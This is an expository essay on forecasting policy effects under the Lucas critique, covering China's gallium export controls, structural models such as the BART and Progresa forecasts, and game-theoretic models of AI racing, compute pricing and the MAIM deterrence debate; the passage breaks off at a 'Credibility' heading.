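The forecast accounts for users economizing and other producers expanding. But it holds the demand curve fixed and assumes that companies will respond to prices as they did before China restricted exports.

| | Estimate for a complete stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | Up about 160 percent | Up over 200 percent from the start of 2025 to April 2026 |
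| American gallium supply | Down 39.5 percent | Metal imports rose from 11,000 to 25,000 kg in 2025, and consumption from 18,700 to 19,000 kg |
| Germanium price | Up 26 percent | The 2025 average was about double that of 2024 |
| American germanium supply | Down 5.5 percent | Imports of metal and dioxide together fell by about a quarter in 2025 |

The gallium price comes from *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole). The import figures come from two Geological Survey summaries, *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). The second also gives the germanium prices.

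The assumption that exports would stop completely was nearly right for gallium. China's ban named only the United States, but Hart and Funaiole report that its exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell by 94 percent in 2025. The assumption that American supply would fall in proportion was much less accurate. Americans bought gallium from Germany, Japan and other countries that recover it from manufacturing scrap, and some Chinese suppliers evaded the ban by mislabeling shipments. Since consumption rose slightly, most of the predicted loss of production probably didn't occur in 2025.

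For germanium, the estimate was too low on both price and lost supply. This may be because it assumes that stocks would replace up to 58 percent of China's net exports. Owners who expect a lasting ban and rising prices have a reason to keep their stocks rather than sell. The fall in imports overstates the shortage, though, if companies had stockpiled. The United States imported 14,000 kg of germanium metal in 2022, over 20,000 kg in each of the next two years, and 7,000 kg in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, suggest that the earlier purchases were partly stockpiling, which would be the same anticipation effect that distorted Nvidia's sales.

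Kumar and Kotasthane conclude from steady American gallium consumption that China raised prices but failed to gain lasting leverage. This is a fair reading of the annual figures up to 2025, but demand for gallium is growing, so steady consumption may hide a shortage. The price reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026. The scrap that replaced direct imports also comes from gallium that China originally produced.

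Suspending the ban in November 2025 didn't restore the trade. Hart and Funaiole cite AXT, a maker of gallium arsenide wafers with factories in China, which said early in 2026 that it had permits to export to Asia and Europe but none for the United States. The 2023 licensing system was still in force, so officials could withhold gallium by not approving applications. Hart and Funaiole offer four possible explanations for the lack of US permits: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to help Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep a bargaining chip. A forecaster who expected the suspension to return supply to its 2022 level would have been wrong under any of these explanations.

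### What forecasts in 2022 and 2023 included

In August 2022, Nvidia forecast its lost sales without mentioning any response by China. The omission hardly mattered because the forecast covered a single quarter and China's first mineral controls were almost a year away.

In October 2022, a senior American official told reporters that the chip controls would become less effective over time if other countries didn't adopt them too, and that foreign competitors might gain at American companies' expense. This warning was about allies, and the official did not estimate the probability or cost of Chinese retaliation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security defended its short notice a year later, China had required licenses for gallium exports for more than two months. But the bureau's argument about stockpiling concerned Chinese companies, not their government.

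In July 2023, Wei predicted that China's countermeasures would escalate if the restrictions on its technology did. He was right that they would escalate, though the threat could have been useful to Beijing even if it had not meant to carry it out. Winston & Strawn told companies to prepare for supply disruptions. Neither Wei nor the law firm gave a probability or estimated the cost.

Nassar and colleagues later estimated the cost of Chinese restrictions of 10 to 100 percent, but they didn't estimate the probability of any of them, writing that it was unclear how much, if anything, China would restrict. An analyst comparing the costs and benefits of a new chip control needs both numbers. For example, if the control raises the chance of a full ban by 50 percentage points, it adds $1.7 billion to the expected cost.

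### Neglected, accepted or unrelated

Critics of the chip controls can argue that retaliation was predictable and that officials neglected it. China's 2020 export control law already allowed reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls. According to USGS (2024), the US government's work on its 2022 list of critical minerals had ranked gallium highest for supply risk. A forecaster in October 2022 therefore had good reason to expect retaliation and could have guessed that it would involve gallium.

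Officials may instead have considered the risk of retaliation and accepted it. Someone who thought the chip controls vital to national security could reasonably have thought them worth $3.4 billion. The Geological Survey published that estimate 13 days before the new controls of December 2024, but nobody has shown that the officials who wrote the controls used it. The estimate didn't exist when they wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules.

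China might also have adopted much of this policy anyway. Chinese regulators had extended licensing to graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024, and Thomson Reuters' *China* (2024) notes that China had issued new regulations on dual-use goods before the American rule of December 2. Restricting raw gallium can also help Chinese companies that make chips from it. These motives explain the draft AI list and the policy of replacing foreign chips well, but they poorly explain a ban on one country announced a day after that country's new controls. China might have built the licensing system anyway, but its decision to use it against the United States that December was very probably retaliation.

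Internal American records from before October 2022 could show whether officials neglected the risk of retaliation or accepted it. A memo estimating the odds and cost of mineral restrictions would suggest they accepted it, while a file that dealt only with chip sales and allies would suggest they neglected it. The drafting dates of the Chinese notices would help test the third explanation, industrial policy, as would China's observable behavior. If Washington relaxed its chip controls and China soon granted gallium licenses to American buyers, retaliation or bargaining would be the better explanation. If gallium stayed scarce for every foreign buyer, industrial policy would look more likely.

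### Mines, substitutes and the rare-earth dispute of 2010

Countries also adapt to retaliatory controls. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with its patrol vessels near disputed islands. Traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. China denied imposing an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later questioned whether Japanese trade data showed one. China had cut its rare earth export quotas for all countries by about 40 percent that July, before the collision.

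China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010, and by the summer of 2011 the prices of some had risen more than tenfold. Japan helped finance the Australian company Lynas, which opened a new mine, and the American company Molycorp reopened an old one in California. Manufacturers learned to use less of the most expensive elements. Prices then collapsed. In 2014, the political scientist Eugene Gholz argued that China's leverage had proved short-lived even in a market it dominated. A forecaster who had multiplied the 2011 prices by the quantities bought before the price rise would have greatly overestimated the lasting cost.

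But the adaptation was incomplete. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, and China still refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). When China began requiring licenses in April 2025, carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago.

Gallium may follow the same course. Schnebele lists new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, although Hart and Funaiole don't expect the plants that the American government is funding to reach full capacity before mid-2027. Investors also have to guess what China will do once the plants are running. The owner of a zinc smelter in Tennessee has considered a $150 million project that could meet up to 80 percent of American demand for gallium and germanium. Suppose it would earn $40 million a year while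 China withholds the metals and nothing while China sells them freely. Ignoring interest, the project would make a profit over ten years only if China withheld the metals more than 37.5 percent of the time.

China can discourage new competitors by selling strategic minerals again, or by making investors think it might. The United States has started a $12 billion stockpile of these minerals, which could give new producers a more reliable customer. But Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage could push prices even higher.

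## Structural models and what they hold fixed

If people's behavior depends on the policy rule, which is what Lucas meant by θ(λ), a forecaster can try to estimate the aims, constraints, and beliefs that produce the behavior. The forecaster can then work out what the same people would do under a new policy. A model built this way is a *structural model*. It still holds something fixed, usually people's aims.

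Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, explain the idea with a family that must choose between school and paid work for a child. The numbers here are illustrative. Parents put an average value of 9,200 pesos on a year of school, with a standard deviation of 4,750 pesos between families, and they choose school if its value to them exceeds the wage the child would give up. The share of children in school is then

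share = Φ((9,200 + subsidy − wage) / 4,750)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its average. Without a subsidy, 60 percent of children attend in villages where a child could earn 8,000 pesos a year, and 75 percent attend where the wage is 6,000.

Nobody in these villages has ever received a school subsidy, but a subsidy of 2,000 pesos makes school cheaper by as much as a wage that is 2,000 pesos lower. The forecast is therefore that the subsidy will raise attendance in the higher-wage villages from 60 to 75 percent.

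### How much structure a question needs

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a forecaster needs to know only the parameters that the policy question requires. A forecaster can predict the effect of the 2,000-peso subsidy by comparing the two groups of villages, without estimating either parameter (9,200 or 4,750). The effect of a 4,000-peso subsidy is harder to forecast if no village has a wage as low as 4,000. The formula gives 86 percent, but that answer depends on parents' values being normally distributed.

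Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, show how simple comparisons can forecast the effects of a planned welfare benefit for mothers who don't work. With a $4,000 benefit, a woman with $5,000 of other income who could earn $20,000 would have $25,000 if she worked and $9,000 if she didn't. A woman with $9,000 of other income who could earn $16,000 already faces the same choice, so her behavior today forecasts what the first woman would do under the program.

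The comparison fails if women feel ashamed to claim welfare, because the woman with $9,000 of her own never has to claim it. Todd and Wolpin point out that researchers can't estimate the size of this stigma from data on people without the program.

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had described the general problem in 1944. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an exact relation between the gas pedal's position and the car's top speed. The relation fails on a hill or when a part of the engine wears out, but the laws of friction and combustion still hold. Haavelmo called a relation more *autonomous* if it holds through more changes elsewhere.

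In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz concluded that a model is structural only relative to a class of changes. The school formula may be structural for subsidies but not for a campaign that persuades parents that school is worth more, since the campaign would change the 9,200. A forecaster who calls a model structural should therefore name the policies it is meant to hold for.

### Forecasting BART's passengers

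In the early 1970s, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway opened around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues tried to forecast how many people would commute on it. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. It was based loosely on a model that predicts travel between districts from their size and the travel time between them. McFadden thought such models couldn't predict the effects of a new kind of transport.

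His team instead modeled each commuter's choice:

probability of option i = exp(Vᵢ) / (sum of exp(V) over all options)

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) reports a model of commuting choices estimated from 771 workers who could drive, share a car or take a bus. The model gives each option a score, V, that depends on its cost, travel time, walking time and other features. Each extra minute of walking lowers V by 0.0689, so adding ten minutes of walking to the bus trip halves the odds of taking the bus rather than driving. A commuter who was equally likely to do either would then take the bus one time in three.

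To forecast BART's share, the modelers scored it with the same weights. This holds fixed how people value time and money, and assumes that anything the model leaves out, such as comfort or safety, matters as much for the train as for the bus.

McFadden's account in Access Magazine (2002) compares the forecasts with what commuters did in 1975.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast share | Actual share |
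|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

Train's results are much less accurate than the BART forecast, which looks almost perfect. His model predicted that 7.5 percent of workers would walk to a BART station and take the train, but only 0.6 percent did. It predicted that 12.3 percent would use BART overall, and 6.8 percent did, so it was not much better than the official forecast.

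The two sets of results probably come from the same people. Without the four workers who walked to BART, Train's sample has 631 workers, of whom 39, or 6.2 percent, used BART. That share and the other actual shares match McFadden's table. His famous comparison therefore seems to leave out walking to BART, the option that the model predicted worst. McFadden says in Access Magazine that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons," because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

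Train looked for the cause of the errors. The formula has a known weakness in that it assumes a new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing one. If 80 percent of commuters drive and 20 percent take the bus, adding a rail line as attractive as the bus would leave 67 percent driving, although most of its passengers might actually come from the bus. Two models without this weakness still overestimated public transport use by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original. The data on walking times were also faulty. But the largest error came at least partly from something about walking to BART that put people off, which forecasters could not have learned from earlier forms of transport.

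### Mexico's school subsidy

Mexico's Progresa program, introduced in 1997, provided a better test. It paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly chose 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as a control group. The benefits came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

Todd and Wolpin built a model in which a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child will go to school, work or stay at home. School was already free, so they couldn't estimate the effect of a subsidy from differences in fees. They used differences in children's wages instead, as in the example of the two groups of villages. They estimated the model from 1,362 households in the control villages and 1,949 in the other villages before the payments began. They then predicted what families would do once they received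 the money, and compared the predictions with what the families did.

Keeping the treated families' later behavior out of the estimation matters because modelers usually adjust a model until it fits their data, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. It is much stronger evidence if the model accurately forecasts how families respond to a payment that nobody in the data had received.

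For children aged 12 to 15, predicted and actual attendance under the program differed by less than one percentage point: 74.9 and 74.4 percent for girls, and 77.1 and 76.3 percent for boys. But attendance would have been fairly high without the payments, so a forecast can come close to the level and still misjudge the effect. For girls in the treated villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, it predicted a similar increase, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model also underestimated attendance without the program by a few points, so the close match in levels is partly due to errors that canceled out.

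It did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, overestimating attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The experimental estimates for these small groups are imprecise too.

Todd and Wolpin could also use the model to estimate the effects of other payment schedules, which the experiment couldn't show because every eligible family had faced the same one. Nearly all children attended grades three to five anyway. Todd and Wolpin calculated that ending the payments for those grades and raising the later ones by about 45 percent would cost the same and increase the share of girls finishing ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points and the share of boys by 3.8. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built a quite different model of the same program and also found a large benefit from moving the money to older children.

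These forecasts hold children's wages fixed. If a national program took many children out of work, employers might offer higher wages to those who remained, and some families would choose work after all. Todd and Wolpin also assumed that control families didn't expect to join the program later. They found no strong sign of anticipation, but the evidence from the other model was mixed.

### What AI policy lacks

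Researchers estimated the BART and Mexican models from data on hundreds or thousands of people making similar choices. But Epoch AI found only 12 developers with AI models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute in 2025, and they differ greatly in size, aims and funding. A structural model with a separate parameter for each difference would fit any record of their behavior but would be useless for forecasting.

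The commuters and families also already differed in what each policy would change. Some commuters had longer walks than others, and some children could earn more than others. Some AI policies would likewise change something that has already varied. A tax on each hour of chip use would raise the cost of training just as a higher rental price does, so developers' responses to past prices could help forecast its effect. A duty to report incidents or let inspectors in is not much like any price that developers have paid. The duty may also carry a stigma, somewhat as welfare does, if customers take a legal label such as "systemic risk" as a warning. Data from before the law can't show how much developers would pay to avoid that stigma.

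### Using responses to past surprises

Some economists try to forecast the effect of a new rule without a complete model of people's aims. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in a broad family of models, a forecaster needs to know only how people respond, under the existing rule, to unexpected changes in current policy and unexpected news about future policy.

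Take a central bank that faces a jump in oil prices and is considering a rule under which its interest rate would rise by one point for each point of inflation. Suppose economists have measured two responses:

- A surprise increase of one point in this quarter's rate alone lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5 points.
- News that next quarter's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by 0.25 points this quarter and 0.5 points next quarter.

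To make interest rates follow the new rule, the forecaster has to combine 0.6 of the surprise with 0.4 of the news.

| | This quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the interest rate, old rule | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, old rule | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Change in the interest rate from the mixture | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Change in inflation from the mixture | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rise in the interest rate, new rule | 1.6 | 0.9 |
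| Inflation, new rule | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Households and firms expect the same interest rates whether the bank adopts the new rule or keeps the old one and announces these departures from it. The method assumes that policy matters to them only through its expected path, so they behave the same way in both cases. It also assumes that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, which is less plausible for very large changes.

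Lucas's own model of sellers in separate markets violates the condition. In that model, sellers respond less to a price surprise when policy becomes more erratic, even if they expect the same average path of policy as before. The condition also fails if a rule changes people's beliefs about something besides interest rates, such as how much the central bank knows about the economy.

In *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, Wang (2026) considers a version in which the central bank surprises people every quarter instead of announcing the whole path at once. Like the sustained stimulus that Leeper and Zha simulated, a long series of surprises in one direction can convince people that the rule has changed. Announcing the path avoids that problem, but economists then usually need to measure responses to more kinds of news.

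Such measurements are possible for monetary policy because central banks decide on the same interest rate many times a year. AI policy has no comparable record. For instance, the American chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2025 each restricted different chips.

### Doubts about aims and restrictions

Lucas hoped that people's tastes and the available technology would stay the same when policy changed. The title of Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) turns his argument against models that rely on this. The objection is a serious one, since a school subsidy may lead parents to value education more once their neighbors' children attend. A compute threshold could likewise change technology by encouraging developers to look for methods that need less compute. One reply, suggested by Hurwicz's definition, is that a parameter only has to stay the same under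 the policy change in question. But the forecaster then has to give a reason to expect that it will, beyond calling the parameter "deep".

Christopher Sims raised a different objection in 1980. Economists separate causes that move together by imposing restrictions, such as assuming that a factor affects one decision but not another. Sims thought many of these restrictions were not credible. Todd and Wolpin, for example, assume that a village's distance from a city affects children's wages but not how much parents value school. If parents near cities value school more because city jobs reward it, attendance will fall less in high-wage villages than it otherwise would. The model would then underestimate how strongly families respond to wages, and therefore to a subsidy.

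Sims proposed models with far fewer restrictions, in which each variable depends on the past values of all the others. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics*, replied that such models can't show the effect of a policy unless economists add restrictions from theory. The Mexican experiment answers Sims better than a general defense of theory does, because the experiment could have shown that the restrictions led to bad forecasts.

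Modelers can also impose too few restrictions without noticing. Keränen (2026), in *A Note on the Identification Step*, examined a worked example by Martin Beraja, whose method compares policy rules without a complete model. Each equation has 12 unknown coefficients and 12 conditions to determine them. Two of the conditions keep last quarter's interest rate and the central bank's random departures from its rule out of the equation. In the example, both affect the economy only by shifting this quarter's interest rate, so the two conditions amount to one. That leaves 11 conditions for 12 coefficients, so models that fit the data equally well can give different forecasts for a new rule. Keränen provides a test that would have caught the problem.

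### Policymakers make choices too

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argued in the early 1980s that Lucas and Sargent's remedy is open to Lucas's own critique. Under the remedy, people forecast policy rationally, while the economist changes the policy rule as if from outside. But policymakers also have aims and constraints, and people who forecast rationally would know that the rule might change and would act accordingly.

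For example, a developer might spend $20 million on safety staff under a strict law and nothing if it were sure there would never be one. If it sees a 30 percent chance of the law, it may already have spent $6 million, so passing the law adds $14 million. An economist who treats the law as a complete surprise would forecast an increase of $20 million.

The reason for a new law matters too. If a legislature acts because of a serious accident, the accident may make developers more careful even without the law. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* therefore proposes modeling policy as a choice. The forecaster would start with a change in policymakers' goals or constraints and work out both the resulting policy and its effects.

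This can improve a forecast of what will happen, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to compare passing the law with rejecting it, given that the accident has already occurred. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, give a procedure for such comparisons. They use the past data to learn about conditions at the time, then replace the equation that explains the policy with the chosen policy. Their procedure justifies treating the vote as a free choice, but it leaves open how long developers will expect the law to last. Balke and Pearl distinguish their problem from the one Lucas raised.

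The objection matters less for routine decisions. *Practical Policy Evaluation* (Kocherlakota 2018) considers a policymaker who makes one in a long series of similar choices, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. Under fairly weak conditions, statistical analysis of past data is enough to find the best choice. A legislature passing its first law on AI has no series of similar past choices to analyze.

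### What a model of an AI developer would need

Todd and Wolpin stress that a structural model needs data on what drives people's decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. Much of what drives an AI developer's decisions is private.

| What to estimate | Data that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much a larger training run adds to profit | Epoch AI's compute estimates, scores on standard tests, some companies' revenue | Profit from each model, and compute figures that developers keep secret |
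| Cost of training | Chip rental prices, and a few published totals such as DeepSeek's | Spending on research and failed runs |
| Cost of complying, both once and for each model | The text of the laws, and developers' published safety frameworks | What developers spend on compliance |
| Profit from delaying or withholding a product | GovAI's record of release dates for 375 models | Profit by product and region |
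| Beliefs about enforcement and future laws | Public statements, and orders placed before chip bans | Developers' private forecasts |
| Costs of being regulated other than money spent on compliance | Behavior under the EU's duties since August 2025 | Similar developers that the duties don't cover |

Developers' beliefs are the hardest of these to measure, because a company lobbying against a law has a reason to misstate what it expects. Its choices also depend on what it thinks its rivals will do.

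Marschak's advice can shorten the list. Forecasting whether developers will shrink their training runs to stay below a threshold requires only the ratio of the cost of compliance to the value of a tenfold increase in compute. In the earlier example, that ratio was 0.1, and developers avoided sizes between the threshold and about 1.26 times the threshold. If researchers observed such a gap in run sizes, they could infer the ratio without knowing either amount and use it to forecast behavior at a different threshold. But Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed compute are too rough to reveal a gap that narrow.

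## Game-theoretic models of AI developers and states

Each developer's choices depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the study of such choices. A game has *players*, the actions open to each of them, and *payoffs*, numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own action alone. To forecast the effect of a new rule, a modeler changes the payoffs or the players' information as the rule would, then works out the new equilibrium.

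### Two games with the same record

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to run safety tests before releasing a model. They may be playing either of two games.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both skip the tests | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one tests | 4 for the skipper, 0 for the tester | 3 for the skipper, 0 for the tester |

In either game, a developer that expects its rival to skip testing gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing, so it skips. If both developers have skipped testing for years, their record is the same in both games.

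Now a government sends inspectors who publicly confirm which developers test, but it doesn't penalize those that don't. In game A, a developer with proof that its rival tests gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing, so it still skips. In game B, it gets 3 by skipping and 4 by testing, so it tests. One developer in game B can therefore start testing, prove it, and expect the other to follow. The proof doesn't have to be perfect, because testing is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival tests is above one half. A forecaster can't tell from past behavior which response to expect, because neither developer has ever had a rival that tested.

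A fine of more than 1 for skipping would make both developers test in either game, so a forecaster can predict its effect without knowing which game they are playing. But if the legislature later repealed the fine, developers in game A would go back to skipping, while those in game B could keep testing because each would expect the other to.

Developers' public statements may not help much in telling which game they are in. When Altman and Brockman called for common limits on AI, they argued that cautious developers fall behind without such limits. A developer in either game could sincerely say this, since in both games each developer does better when both test than when both skip testing. A developer's support for a rule therefore doesn't show that it would comply without a penalty.

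Economists call game A a Prisoner's Dilemma and game B a Stag Hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent races for more capable AI and the Stag Hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the case for racing treats the contest between states as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and disputes that case partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also notes that the order of the payoffs in its game matters, but not their size. The forecast therefore depends on a judgment about what states want, because that judgment sets the order.

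### The race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modeled teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

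Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its *enmity* toward the other teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. The result depends on what they know when they choose their safety levels.

- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, or half of ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at full safety, so the gain is half of ε. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs half of ε. A larger cut costs more than it gains. Both teams therefore choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
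- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** In equilibrium it chooses s = x/2. A weak team will probably lose if it is careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one third.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader can't choose a safety level greater than its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and chooses 0.5, its rival can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.2 and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, or full safety if its lead is at least 1. The average risk is 5/12.

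More information can raise the danger because teams learn when the race is close. If the two teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.5, the leader's risk of disaster is 10 percent when it knows only its own capability and 70 percent when both teams know both. More information lowers the risk in a lopsided race. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, the risk falls from 25 percent to zero because the leader knows it can be careful and still win. On average, the increase in risk from close races is larger than the decrease from lopsided ones.

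The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks. Publishing every team's capability can also lower the risk when both enmity and μ are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

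Suppose that a law makes two developers publish their capabilities, and a forecaster assumes the risk will stay the same as before the law. In the first row of the table, the forecast would be 33 percent and the true figure 42 percent, even though the developers' goals have not changed. In another model, the forecast could be too high instead of too low. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

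The effect of a transparency law also depends on what developers have to reveal. In game B, a developer runs safety tests if it has proof of its rival's *safety* tests, whereas Armstrong and colleagues consider information about *capability*. A law could reveal both, and the two kinds of information could have opposite effects. Armstrong and colleagues didn't estimate enmity or capability from data, or compare their model's predictions with a real race.

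### Changing the price of compute

Jensen and colleagues ask how a change in the price of compute would affect safety. A government could raise the price with a tax, and a government or a cloud company could lower it with a subsidy. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

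A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize if no disaster occurs, and everyone suffers a loss if one does.

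When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes. With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that this makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and not otherwise. To see why, suppose that a developer halves both kinds of compute. Its safety is then multiplied by

(1/2)^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding a disaster starts at 80 percent. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 83 percent, because the loss of performance makes the system easier to keep safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 77 percent, because the cut in safety work matters more.

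Developers' responses to past chip prices can't show whether a tax on compute would make AI safer, because the answer depends on α, β and θ. Jensen and colleagues base the performance equation on experiments with neural networks, but acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety grows with compute. They assume values for the parameters and don't test any predictions against developers' behavior.

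A subsidy for one developer can lower or raise safety, depending on its size. A small subsidy can lower safety by encouraging the recipient to compete harder. A very large one puts the recipient's rivals so far behind that it can win easily and spend heavily on safety. This result depends on a fixed prize, because a developer that earns more from a better model even without competition would have a reason to keep spending on performance.

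Subsidizing the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more cautious developer is reliably the better choice only if the two developers disagree greatly about how hard safety is to achieve. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computing equilibria for many parameter values, so the results are patterns in the model rather than theorems. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although a large subsidy for one company might well drive others out.

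### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States may also race, and a disaster caused by one could harm them all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to work out how high the costs must be for a pause to serve each state's own interest. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is.

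A model can produce either result depending on whether it assumes that a state makes itself safer by pausing. Suppose that one of two states racing alone creates a 20 percent chance of a disaster for both. If a second racer adds no risk, a state whose rival is racing faces a 20 percent chance whether or not it joins, so the size of the disaster can't affect its choice. If the second racer adds an independent 20 percent chance, joining raises the total to 36 percent, which is a reason to stay out if the disaster would be bad enough.

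*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that threats could restrain states that would otherwise race to build superintelligence. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and they couldn't trust it to keep a promise not to. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded, beginning with cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes if necessary. A state that expects this has less reason to race. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates and defends the argument.

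Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, object that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage. In a simple version of the choice, the state races if

(1 − q) × W + q × L > H

where q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, W is the value of success, L is the payoff after sabotage, and H is the payoff from stopping voluntarily. Let W be 10, and let L and H both be 0. Even if q is 0.8, racing is worth 2 and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. The threat would work if sabotage brought further losses that pushed L below −2.5, or if the rival also stopped and a shared pause was worth more than 2.

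Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a determined racer, because the racer must spend resources protecting its project and may choose less alarming methods. They also doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. That would raise H for the United States.

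#### Observation

States have to notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor signs of progress, since DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed less computing power than they expected. A state might also mistake an ordinary cloud service's chip purchases for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose 5 percent of large projects are dangerous, and spies flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would then be harmless.

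Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race toward superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, though that would be closer to blackmail than to stopping a dangerous project.

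The two sides also disagree about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took days, a rival might notice too late.

#### Credibility

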